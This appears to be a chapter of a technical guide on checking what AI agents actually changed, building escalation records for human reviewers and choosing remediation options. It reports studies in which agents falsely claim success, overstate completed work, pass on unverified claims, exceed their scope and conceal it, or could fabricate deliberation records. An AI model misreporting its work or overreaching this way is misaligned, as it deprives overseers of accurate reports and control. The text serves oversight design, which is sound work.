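The *execution outcome*, E, is the precise form of the observed effects. It contains the changes that evidence from the database attributes to this execution, written in the same format:

E = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid; insert notification for 4711 }

The deviation consists of the effects in E but not in A and those in A but not in E, so a wrong value appears in both groups. In one test, a customer wanted to cancel the unshipped phone case in an order and keep the phone that had already arrived. The approved outcome included a refund of 35. When the experimenters changed the refund to 36, the comparison showed an unapproved refund of 36 and a missing refund of 35, and EffectMatch rejected the result even though the cancellation was correct.

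E can include only effects that the observer can detect. The *observation boundary* is the set of data, and of routes by which changes spread, for which the observer can determine what changed. If the boundary around invoice 4711 covered only the invoices table, E would equal A and nobody would learn of the notification. An observer that monitored only the developer's old mirror would have missed the deletion of the live files. The boundary should therefore be based on how the system is built and be wider than the request. In the paper's database tests, it covered 11 to 13 tables, including some that the task had no reason to touch.

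The comparison has three possible results:

- **EXACT:** E is complete within the boundary, and E = A.
- **DIVERGED:** E is complete within the boundary, and E ≠ A.
- **INDETERMINATE:** Nobody has established that E is complete.

E is complete if the evidence covers every change within the boundary at the chosen level of detail, preserves the details and repetitions that the comparison needs, and links each change to this execution. A long audit log doesn't prove that E is complete, since it may lack a necessary record. EXACT doesn't rule out effects outside the boundary, such as an e-mail from a service that the observer can't see.

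A designer also has to choose how detailed the comparison should be. A coarse comparison counts the writes to each table, which is enough to reveal the extra notification. But it would treat two imports of 200 customers as identical if they differed only in one customer's name. Another choice is whether to compare every write or only the net change. If an action sets a price wrongly and then restores it, the net change is empty, although on a live system somebody may have bought at the wrong price in between.

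### When the result is unknown

As with the flight booking that returned an error, a retry after a lost reply may pay invoice 4711 twice, while recording a success may leave it unpaid but marked as settled. INDETERMINATE stops both the retry and the later steps until somebody finds out what happened. Unlike DIVERGED, which marks a known deviation that needs remediation, INDETERMINATE calls for more evidence first, because trying to recover a payment that never went out would be a new mistake.

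Besides lost replies, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists other sources of uncertainty, including changes that take time to become visible, requests that a service carries out only in part, and conflicts with somebody else's change. When a reply is unclear, the paper's program checks the state of the system. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the program repeats the action only on "false". The program was tested in a simulator on a job that included sending a new customer exactly one welcome message. At the highest rate of injected faults, an agent that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for the agent with the checks. Some duplicates are hard to avoid because the check may read outdated data.

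However, the published procedure returns "failure" if the state is still unknown when the permitted checks run out. This is a weakness, because whoever receives that answer may try again.

In 30 completed test episodes, the full check in *AgentEval* (2026) returned 23 passes, two failures and five unknowns. A check that looked only at whether the agent had reached the goal found the same 23 passes but classed the other seven as failures. Because that check had only two possible verdicts, a reviewer who received those seven would have started by treating five unknowns as failures.

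Caution can also block correct results. Zhang and colleagues stopped EffectMatch 90 times after it had saved a correct result but before it had saved its verdict. All 90 results stayed blocked because no new process could find a verdict, and in practice somebody would have to reconcile each one. A system that often returns INDETERMINATE will build up a queue of this work, so services that let a program look up the status of an earlier request are preferable.

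### Who writes the expectation and who reports the result

In Zhang and colleagues' design, the task owner or the application supplies A, an observation interface in the system that changed supplies the evidence for E, and a separate program compares them and keeps the verdict. The agent supplies neither A nor E. If it derives A from its own command or reports E itself, the comparison becomes self-attestation, which shows only that the agent's own claims are consistent. In the mirror case, an agent could have produced its expectation by listing everything its script was about to delete. That list would have included the live files, so the result would have matched it exactly.

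The evidence against relying on agents' own reports is strong. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, gave agents built on seven models two jobs in a live storage service, copying a file to another site and deleting a file from every site. Before each job, an operator set the required result and a 30-second deadline. A program outside the agent's session then read the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. Each job had 56 trials without injected faults. The table compares less demanding ways of deciding that a job is done with that program's verdict.

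| Evidence that the job is done | Copies wrongly accepted, of 23 that missed the deadline | Copies not accepted, of 33 that met it | Deletions wrongly accepted, of 16 that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An AI judge reading the agent's transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

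In 20 of the 21 false reports on copies, the agent had checked the service before reporting, so a failure to check doesn't explain them. Six times it saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. Five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully, and four times it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. In the remaining five cases the file did arrive, but late. The AI judge, by contrast, accepted no failed jobs, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, presumably because a transcript alone seldom proves that a file is gone everywhere.

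The reference verdict for copies is based on the number of bytes, not the contents, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass.

Software work shows a similar pattern. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it collected (69.3%) as overstating what the work achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported that it was done, but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the requested change was tracking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Having a second agent confirm the first agent's report is therefore a weak remedy unless the second agent checks the system directly.

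Agents can still benefit from knowing the expected effect. When Orzechowski and colleagues gave them the exact target, the condition and the deadline, the number of copies that missed the deadline fell from 23 to 8 of 56. But the agents reported 6 of those 8 as complete, so the independent check was still necessary.

The expected effects also have to come from an authorised source. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the approved outcome with one that matched the action's effects but came from an unauthorised source. A full audit of the effects accepted the match in all 20 runs. EffectMatch rejected all 20 because it also checks who issued the approval.

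Specifying the expected effects probably takes more work than any other part of the process. For their independently approved tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote specifications by hand and calculated the right refunds, prices and statuses separately from the agent's tools. In a pilot, Orzechowski and colleagues used a fixed prompt to reconstruct the required result for all 112 of their goals, but those goals followed two templates. A request to "tidy up the staging environment" has no such template. Someone who can't list the exact changes can still set limits, for instance that nothing outside a named folder may disappear.

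### How EffectMatch performed

The largest experiment used 206 public tasks from STATE-Bench, a set of simulated shopping, customer-support and travel jobs. Zhang and colleagues ran each task cleanly and saved the result as the expected one. They then replayed the tool calls three times unchanged, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler safeguard that discards the result whenever a tool reports an error.

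| Outcome in 618 runs per row | Direct execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged calls: correct final state | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out: wrong result saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated: wrong result saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The simpler safeguard missed every harmful duplication, because repeating a valid call needn't cause an error. It also left 21 clean runs without the correct result, because the agent had recovered from an error along the way. The experiment shows that EffectMatch reliably enforces the expectations it is given. Because those expectations came from earlier runs of the same tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can write good ones in advance.

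In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues worked out the expected result for 12 of the tasks from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules before running anything. They then injected four kinds of fault: a missing write, a duplicate write, an altered value and an unrelated change to an account's e-mail address. Thirty-nine combinations of task and fault produced a wrong result, and the researchers ran each three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 clean ones. It also correctly accepted 27 runs in which a duplicated call made no difference to the final state. However, the researchers chose these 12 tasks because the requests settled every detail, which many real requests don't.

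Another test used three tasks on PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, to compare EffectMatch with rules in AgentSpec, a system that checks an agent's calls. The rules stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command. When hidden triggers caused the fault, the rules let through all 27 wrong results, while EffectMatch rejected them all.

The experimenters ran *ablations*, removing one part of the system and repeating the test to see what that part contributes. Without the comparison, all 27 wrong database results and all 117 wrong business results went through. When they kept the comparison but E lacked the extra write, the wrong result went through in all 20 runs. The same happened when they removed the link between an approval and the exact result that EffectMatch had inspected. A permit for an invoice marked "paid" then allowed a substitute marked "cancelled". Because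 the experimenters designed each fault to exploit the part they had removed, these results don't measure how often such faults occur.

Tests with live agents are less informative about safety. In 108 episodes on six tasks, every agent reached the right result, so there were no mistakes for EffectMatch to catch. However, EffectMatch left three correct results unsaved because the agent never called the tool that ends the task. The researchers had to add an automatic final check and rerun those episodes.

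The added delay was small. On 18 simulated tasks, the median run took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but the increase was only 1.08 milliseconds. Checking every route to a lasting change took longer, raising the median time for one PostgreSQL operation from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the seconds a language model often needs to choose its next step. The table lock may matter more, since EffectMatch holds it from the first reading until commit or rollback, and other users who want to change those tables presumably have to wait.

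All of this depends on a tightly controlled setting. The PostgreSQL version works only with tables, triggers and functions registered in advance, and administrators must not change that configuration while an action runs. Zhang and colleagues implemented three of the benchmark's 21 database tasks. Many outside services don't let a program hold a change for inspection. For those, EffectMatch can restrict the request, read the state afterwards and block later steps, but it can't undo the change. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 changed issue titles and blocked the next step each time, but the changes remained.

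### Effects without an exact expected value

When an agent changes a server's configuration, some effects can be listed in advance, such as the new text of a file. Others are measurements that vary even when nothing is wrong, such as the number of failed requests in the next ten minutes. Nobody can approve an exact number for these in advance, so the expectation has to be a baseline and a *tolerance band*, the range around the baseline that counts as normal.

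The system's behavior before the change can serve as a baseline, but traffic varies by hour, so a service that slows down at noon may just be busy. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes before-and-after comparison as risky and prefers a *canary*, a small part of the service that receives the change for a limited time while the rest serves as a control. Both parts run at the same time and serve roughly the same users. They have to be measured separately because the total can hide a fault in the canary. If a faulty change makes 20% of requests fail and the canary handles 5% of the traffic, the failure rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point.

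Agents often act on things that have no control group. A company with one invoices table, for example, has no untouched part of it to use for comparison. The best available baseline is then probably the same hour in earlier weeks, with a wider band because the match is worse.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of baseline. Google recommends measuring failed requests and response times rather than processor use, which can rise without users noticing. An average can also hide harm. If 99 videos start 10 milliseconds sooner and one starts 990 milliseconds later, the average is unchanged. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) argue that the slowest starts matter most at Netflix, because the viewers affected already have poor connections and are more likely to leave. They therefore compare the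 whole distribution of delays.

### A narrow band and a wide one

A constructed example shows how the width of the band works. Suppose that a service normally fails 1% of requests and that a faulty change doubles this to 2%. A monitor counts failures in the first 1,000 requests after each change. On average it will see ten after a harmless change and 20 after a faulty one. If requests fail independently, the binomial distribution gives these error rates:

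| The monitor raises an alarm above | Harmless changes that raise an alarm | Faulty changes that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 failures | 21% | 4% |
| 15 failures | 5% | 15% |
| 20 failures | 0.15% | 56% |

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes and 20 are faulty. The narrow band (limit 12) catches about 19 of the faults but raises about 200 false alarms. The wide band (limit 20) raises only one or two false alarms but misses 11 faults. The middle setting raises about 47 false alarms and 17 real ones, so if each alarm started a rollback automatically, most rollbacks would undo sound changes. Real failures also tend to cluster, for instance when a shared network has trouble, so false alarms would probably be more common than in the table.

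More data reduces both errors. With 10,000 requests and a limit of 150 failures, the monitor would almost never make either one, but by then a faulty change would have caused about 100 extra failures instead of ten.

Lindon and colleagues use a formula that shows how precision grows with the number of measurements. For a single look at *n* measurements, the 95% confidence band around the measured distribution extends this far on each side:

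ε = √( ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n )

With 1,000 measurements, the margin ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If 90% of 1,000 videos started within two seconds, the true share is probably between about 86% and 94%. With 10,000 measurements, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 percentage points.

The formula is meant for a single check, but people who fear a fault check repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor in the example applied its limit of 15 to ten successive batches of 1,000 requests, a harmless change would have about a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm. Lindon and colleagues found that engineers at Netflix repeated tests designed for a single use. They propose a *sequential test*, which widens the bands so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen level however often anyone checks. They also add a rule for stopping when any remaining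 difference is too small to matter, because otherwise a test of a harmless change might never end.

Watching more measurements has a similar cost, because each one can raise a false alarm. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen at most.

A system can also derive its bands from past changes. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google service that does this. It only observes changes, which other tools carry out, and returns PASS, FAIL, or NONE if it can't reach a verdict. If a measurement usually fails during changes of a certain type, the service treats the failure as normal and ignores it. Davidovič and Beyer warn that the service can therefore come to accept a dangerous change if someone keeps retrying it. An agent that retries automatically could cause this faster than an engineer could, so a designer should probably keep the agent's failed attempts out of the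 baseline.

### How long to watch

A check can run before a successful action has taken effect. In the storage experiment without injected faults, 37 of the 56 copies eventually arrived. None had arrived after 10 seconds, 33 had arrived after 30 seconds, and 36 had arrived after 40. A monitor that made its only check at 10 seconds would have marked all 37 successful copies as failed.

A check made too early can also miss a fault that returns. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. The observation window therefore has to extend past the time when the expected effects should appear, long enough to show that they persist.

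A system can take longer to accept a change than to reject it. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a system that analyzes a new version for longer before extending it to all servers, but rolls back soon after a check starts to fail. This is sensible when rolling back causes little disruption. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a similar system for Microsoft's cloud network. An agent compares each device's state with the one the repair plan predicted and keeps monitoring for a set period. If measurements worsen beyond a threshold, the system rolls back the repair.

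Some harm will appear only after any reasonable observation window has closed. Google notes that performance faults typically show only under heavy load, so a change made at three in the morning may look fine until the afternoon. A wrong tax rate may go unnoticed until the end of the quarter. Work can't wait that long, but a designer can schedule a second comparison for the first busy period or the next closing of the accounts, and keep the snapshot, the baseline and the record of expected effects until then.

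## Write the escalation record

When a comparison finds a deviation or can't establish what happened, a reviewer may have to decide what to do. The reviewer usually hasn't followed the agent's work and may have only minutes to decide. They base the decision on the *escalation record*, a structured account of the act and its effects.

### Ten fields and who fills them

Three parties could fill in the record: the agent, the *runtime* (the program that carries out the agent's tool calls) and an independent *observer* that measures what changed, such as a database's audit facility.

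| Field | What goes wrong without it | Who should fill it |
|---|---|---|
| The act and its exact arguments | The reviewer judges a description such as "removed old files" instead of the command | Runtime, copying the call |
| Who authorised it | The reviewer doesn't know whom to ask about the purpose | Runtime, from the stored approval |
| Expected effects | The reviewer can't tell an intended change from a mistake | Runtime, copying the list fixed before the act |
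| Observed effects | The reviewer has to believe the agent | Observer |
| Deviation | The reviewer has to compare two lists in a hurry | Runtime, by comparing them |
| What nobody could observe | Missing evidence looks like good news | Observer, from the limits of what it covers |
| What is still changing | The reviewer decides about a state that no longer exists | Observer, with the time of its last reading |
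| Whether and until when somebody can undo it | The reviewer checks carefully and answers too late | Runtime, from a rehearsed rollback; the observer checks for later edits |
| What a program has already done | The reviewer orders a second refund | Runtime, from its log; the observer confirms the result |
| The decision required, and by when | The reviewer answers a different question | Runtime, from rules that a person set in advance |

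Exact arguments are necessary but may not be readable. If they contain an opaque identifier, such as the ID of PocketOS's volume, the runtime should look up what it refers to and put the name beside the identifier.

An escalation record needs to show whose credentials were used for a change and who, if anyone, approved it. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), a deliberately incomplete design note, separates the participant responsible for a task from the authenticated actor and ties each change to the request that authorised it. The token used to delete PocketOS's volume belonged to Crane, but Crane had not approved the deletion, so a record that gave only the account would have pointed to the wrong person.

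The agent does not fill in any of the ten fields. Its explanation can still be useful, because it may mention earlier attempts or a reason that no measurement would reveal. In the mirror case, the agent's message was the first warning anyone had. The explanation belongs at the end of the record, labeled as the agent's unverified account.

### Agents that overreach and hide it

Honest errors are reason enough to keep the agent away from these fields, but some agents also conceal what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that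 could have fooled the user even on closer review. Reviewers who had only the agent's account would have been worst informed about the cases that most needed their decision.

No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents if someone had applied it. This is a good argument for building the escalation record from the runtime's log, but selection bias weakens it, because an incident in which an agent successfully erased its log would be less likely to end up in the collection. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

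The collection also can't show how common such behaviour is. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, in which staff found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

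### The escalation request in Sato's draft

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard form for an escalation. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, dated 5 September 2026, is a work in progress and not an adopted standard. In June, the IETF's page for an earlier version listed no publication stream.

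In Sato's design, a controller outside the agent decides when a person has to step in, for instance because a policy requires it or because the agent has declared itself unsure. The controller then blocks further changes to the object concerned and sends an escalation request, which contains:

- identifiers for the event, the session, the object and the agent's authorisation
- the reason for the escalation
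- a summary of what the agent declared beforehand: its goal, its type of reasoning, its confidence and the action it requested
- the object's current state and the actions that approval would make available
- the people to contact, in order, and how long each has to answer
- a summary of the agent's trust score and its trend
- the controller's digital signature

The reviewer replies with one of six types of decision.

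An event needs an extra package, the *observation package*, when an agent finds evidence of serious harm or a legal violation, such as money laundering, in data that it may legitimately read. The package lists each piece of evidence with a description and a source, along with the laws that apply and any deadline for reporting to an authority. The evidence must not contain personal data.

The *options package* is for an agent that is running out of resources. In Sato's example, a user asks for research, a report and e-mails to all clients. The whole job needs about 95,000 tokens (the units of text providers use to measure language model usage), and 45,000 are left. The research would be complete after 40,000 and the report after 60,000. The reviewer can stop after the research, pay for more tokens or wait seven hours until the budget resets. The package shows what the user would have at each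 stopping point, which is more useful than a budget warning alone.

Neither package has fields for expected and observed effects. The closest match is a *deliberation record*, in which the controller compares the action the agent declared with the action it then attempted. For invoice 4711 the two would be identical, so this comparison would miss the notification the trigger added. Sato's request is therefore better suited to approving an action beforehand than to judging its results.

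The draft also needs more editing. Several sections were missing from one version, and Sato restored them in the next. One field of the observation package is still mandatory only for a class of event that doesn't use the package.

### A complete record for invoice 4711

EffectMatch would have rolled back the change to invoice 4711 before the database saved it. Suppose instead that the comparison ran just after the save, so there is a change to undo. The names, times and mail schedule below are invented.

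| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | 14:02:10, production accounts database: `UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 4711 AND status = 'pending'` |
| Authorised by | Maria Ortiz, accounts payable, at 13:58, for this change and one execution. Account used: accounts-agent. |
| Expected effects | Invoice 4711 status: pending → paid. No other change. |
| Observed effects | Invoice 4711 status: pending → paid. One new row in the notifications table, with a message to the vendor that the invoice has been paid. Audit entries 88120 and 88121. |
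| Deviation | One unapproved effect, the notification, which a database trigger added. No approved effect is missing. |
| Not observed | Whether the bank has sent the money. The observer covers 12 tables in the accounts database, but neither the bank nor the mail service. |
| Still changing | The mail service collects new notifications at 14:30. At the last reading, 14:03:05, nobody had edited either row. |
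| Reversible until | 14:30 for both changes. After that, nobody can recall the message, only send a correction. |
| Done automatically | At 14:02:11 the runtime paused the agent and stopped the reconciliation job from using invoice 4711. It has reversed nothing. |
| Decision required | By 14:25: should the vendor get the message, and should the invoice stay marked as paid? If nobody answers, the runtime removes the message and leaves everything else as it is. |

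The agent's own report might follow, under its separate label: "Invoice 4711 is marked as paid." That is true, but it omits the notification.

The most useful entry is probably the one about the bank, because the reviewer can check it by calling the bank or looking at the account. If the money has gone out, the message is accurate and can be sent. If it hasn't, the reviewer should remove the message and set the invoice back to pending. If the reviewer can't find out by 14:25, the cautious choice is to remove only the message. Setting the invoice back to pending as well could lead to a second payment if the bank has already paid.

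The mail schedule sets the deadline. The runtime has to remove the row and confirm the removal before 14:30, so the reviewer has until 14:25. A standard one-hour deadline would have expired after the message went out.

Now suppose that the reviewer gets this instead:

> Anomaly detected. Continue?

"Continue" could mean sending the notification, restarting the agent or dismissing the warning. The reviewer can't tell whether the action has already run, so "no" might undo a change, prevent one or leave the agent paused. The message omits the invoice number the reviewer would need to ask the bank, the name of someone to call, and the fact that waiting until 14:30 would answer half the question. "Anomaly" suggests a fault, although the notification may be the company's normal practice, and "Continue?" makes "yes" sound like the usual answer. Afterwards, the log would show that a person had approved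 something, but not which action they had approved.

A somewhat better message would be "Unexpected notification while processing invoice 4711. Roll back?" The reviewer could now find the invoice, but would probably agree to the rollback without thinking of the bank. A short message that leaves out the uncertainty that should decide the answer can be more dangerous than an obviously useless one, which at least makes people look further.

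### Too much trace

One could avoid leaving anything out by attaching the agent's whole *trace*, the log of its messages, tool calls and results. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, a study from October, tested how well AI monitors find the decisions that a user ought to check, and the evidence for them. They built three tests from software projects, each with 100 examples:

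- In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a project's description. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each project's code that contradicted its description but still passed the existing tests. The monitor had to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions in which a user had objected to something that a coding agent did, and cut each session off just before the objection. The monitor had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite the evidence.

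Eight language models served as monitors. Each worked once from the raw material and once with an *evidence-grounded behaviour graph*. A program that uses no language model builds the graph from a trace. It splits the trace into pieces, records each piece's source, and groups the pieces by what the user demanded, what the agent did and how the agent responded. It then sorts these groups by task. For code, the groups are conditions, operations and results.

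| Test and score for finding the evidence, from 0 to 1 | Raw material, range over eight models | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: match with the relevant code | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap: match with the changed lines | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: share of sessions with at least one correct citation | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

The graph improved these scores for every model, but even the best model cited no correct evidence in 39% of the FeedbackTrace sessions. Seven of the eight models in that test also got better at identifying the decision itself, as judged by two other language models.

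Monitors did worse on longer sessions. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by size and averaged the results of three monitors. With raw traces, the share with a correct citation was 67% in the shortest third (median about 9,500 tokens) and 42% in the longest (median about 86,000). Using the graph raised the share in the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Some of the gap between the shortest and longest thirds may be due to harder decisions in the longer sessions.

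The arrangement of the evidence mattered as well as its amount. When the researchers kept the same evidence but stopped grouping it by activity, the share of correct citations fell by 12 percentage points for two of the monitors and by four for the third. The three monitors that Sun and colleagues examined failed on 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the monitor and the judge, even though the text they received contained the relevant events in every failed session.

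The monitors also raised many false alarms. A separate test used 50 sessions that contained something the user should be told and 50 that did not. When GPT-5.6 Luna read raw traces, it flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alarms barely distinguished between them. GLM-5.3 was more selective. With the graph, it flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second, but this meant it missed nearly half of the sessions the user should have heard about. Neither model should decide alone what a reviewer sees.

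All of this concerns AI monitors, which read differently from people, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the graph helps a human reviewer. People would probably also struggle with an 86,000-token trace, which is about as long as a novel, particularly with a deadline in 20 minutes. The record should therefore start with the deviation and the decision required, and link each entry to the part of the trace or audit log that supports it. A fixed program can assemble most of this from the ten fields, without using a language model to judge what is important.

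Sato forbids anyone who delivers an escalation request to modify, redact or summarise it. This sensibly protects the reviewer from a messaging service omitting inconvenient details, but it makes the request's original length more important, because nobody may shorten it later. To keep the request both complete and quick to read, the system could store the full record and have the controller itself produce a short version that links to it.

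### Recommendations that anchor the reader

People who see a proposed answer first tend to judge the evidence in relation to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. If the record for invoice 4711 opened with "Recommended: roll back", a hurried reviewer might look for reasons to agree and skip the line about the bank.

To reduce this risk, Sato requires the options to appear in random or alphabetical order, with descriptions free of urgency and judgement. For example, the agent may write "This action will delete the booking record" but may not add "unfortunately". If a classifier finds loaded wording in the agent's text, the controller replaces the text with its own.

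The controller may mark one option as recommended, and must do so in the options package. That label probably influences the reader more than alphabetical order or a stray adverb. The controller is supposed to prefer the viable option that delivers the most value, but the package describes value in a sentence such as "Research findings available", which a program can't rank without a further rule. The agent's trust score could also sway the reader, although a good score is weak evidence that this notification should go out.

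Recommendations are sometimes useful, for instance when an engineer has written a tested procedure for the fault. A recommendation should come after the observed effects and the gaps, and include its author and the fact that would reverse it, so that the reviewer knows what to check before agreeing. For invoice 4711, it might be "Remove the message, unless the bank confirms payment (accounts team's standing rule)".

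### Gaps that look like results

One of Sun and colleagues' case studies shows how an accurate entry can mislead. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make an experiment pipeline more efficient and verify it, including a live call to an outside service. The supplied check tested whether a response existed and had the right form. All four parts passed, but the response was a saved one and nobody had contacted the service. In its ordinary configuration, Codex reported that the verification had passed. With a review procedure built on the graph, it found that no live requests had been made and reported the connection as unverified. Sun and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the case does not measure how reliably the procedure solves the problem.

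"Four of four checks passed" would also have been correct in an escalation record, but the entry is safe only if it includes what the checks covered. Each entry about effects should therefore distinguish "checked, none found" from "not checked" and "could not check", and should never use an empty field for any of them.

A confidence score is a poor substitute for a statement of what the agent hasn't checked. Sato's request includes the agent's declared confidence as a number, but a reviewer can't tell from 0.9 whether the doubt concerns the invoice, the vendor or the bank. "We have not checked the bank" is less precise, but the reviewer then knows what to check. The observation package also grades evidence of legal violations as suspicious, probable or evident, but Sato leaves open how a controller should assign the grades.

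### Records that somebody can alter

The division of labour in the first table achieves nothing if the agent can edit the record or the log the runtime builds it from. The record should go to a store where the runtime can add entries but not change them, and the agent can't write at all.

Sato has the controller sign each request, which shows who issued the text and makes any later change detectable. The signature can't show that the contents were true, and Sato discusses an agent that fills its deliberation record with alternatives it never considered and made-up reasons for rejecting them. The controller must check that the earlier declarations cited in the record exist in the log, but this can't establish whether the reasons are genuine. This limit is another argument for showing the reviewer measured effects before any reasoning.

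The reviewer also signs the decision. This second signature covers the event's number, the reviewer's identity, the decision and the time, but not the action or its arguments. Anyone who wants to prove that a person approved a particular action must therefore verify both signatures and confirm that the signed request describes that action.

Even with this, it may be unclear which version of the record a reviewer approved. If another problem arises while the reviewer is deciding, the controller adds it to the existing request and delivers the new version under the same event number. Suppose Ortiz's manager approves the notification at 14:10, just as an update arrives saying that the bank has rejected the payment. The timestamp in the manager's signature would be the only clue to which version was on the screen. The draft could fix this by having the reviewer's signature also cover a *hash*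 of the record, a short code computed from its full text that changes if the text does. The controller could then refuse an approval of an outdated version and prompt the manager to read the new line.

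## Give the reviewer usable options

Rejecting an action after it has run does not by itself undo its effects. The reviewer has expressed disapproval but hasn't chosen what state the system should end up in.

Approval prompts in agent products rarely offer much more than yes or no. According to the survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and Manus's default settings offer only "allow" and "deny". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit an action's arguments, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plan. All of these prompts concern actions that have not yet run.

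Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, separate intervention, which decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, from remediation. Their controller has six possible responses to a proposal: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause or deny. Rollback and compensation need their own authorisation. The separation matters because the controller ranks responses by strictness and applies the strictest when rules produce different ones. If rollback were at the top of that ranking, one strict rule could reverse a payment even where the reversal would do more harm than the payment. Bhadane and colleagues' software still lists rollback as a seventh response.

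### Before the action runs

A reviewer who sees a proposed action can use seven options. The last column gives the closest decision type in Sato's IETF draft.

| Option | When it fits | What can go wrong | Sato's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action and its likely effects match the task | The facts change before the action runs | APPROVE |
| Allow with constraints | The action is right but too broad | The constraint misses the dangerous part | APPROVE_WITH_CONSTRAINTS |
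| Ask for evidence | One missing fact would settle the matter | Work waits, and the agent may supply the fact itself | None |
| Redirect | The goal is right but the method is wrong | Nobody examines the reviewer's alternative as closely as the agent's proposal | REDIRECT |
| Defer | The reviewer can't judge yet | An outside deadline passes | DEFER |
| Refuse | This action is wrong but the rest of the job is sound | The agent finds another route to the same effect | DENY, for some requests |
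| Terminate | Nobody should rely on the agent or the job any longer | Half-finished work stays behind | TERMINATE |

A sixth general type in the draft, APPROVE_WITH_PAYMENT, only buys more resources for a job that is running out of them.

Constraints are probably the most underused of these options. The developer in the mirror case could have allowed the cleanup script to delete at most 7,400 files, enough for the mirror's 7,332, which would have limited the damage to other files. But a program has to enforce such a limit while the script runs. Sato's design applies constraints in a policy check before the action starts, so a deletion limit would help only if somebody could count the deletions in advance. An expiry time has a similar weakness because it controls only when an action may start, so a long deletion can run past it.

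The draft gives the reviewer no way to refuse one action in an ordinary escalation and let the agent continue with the rest. DENY exists only for requests to clarify or confirm an action beforehand, and Sato notes that its status as a separate type is still unsettled. Otherwise, the reviewer has to name a different action or end the session. Ending the session also cancels the agent's authorisation, which is a drastic response to one bad proposal.

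In Sato's design, the reviewer judges whether the action is appropriate, and the controller then checks whether the rules permit it, so approval doesn't override policy. If the reviewer redirects the agent to an action the rules forbid, the reviewer may choose again within the same escalation.

### After the action has run

| Option | When it fits | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the deviation | The extra effect is harmless or normal practice | The same fault may pass unnoticed next time |
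| Contain | Effects are still spreading or the cause is unclear | Other work that needs the paused agent or account |
| Roll back everything | The old state was sound and nobody has used the new one | Correct parts of the action, and other people's later work |
| Roll back part | Somebody can separate the faulty effect from the sound ones | The remaining effects may contradict each other |
| Compensate | The effect has reached somebody outside | The second effect may fail or be wrong too |
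| Repair forward | The old state is lost or faulty, or too much has happened since | A wrong diagnosis adds new damage |

Containment rarely resolves a case, but it gives the reviewer time to choose among the other options. It should often come first, followed by a second decision once somebody understands what happened.

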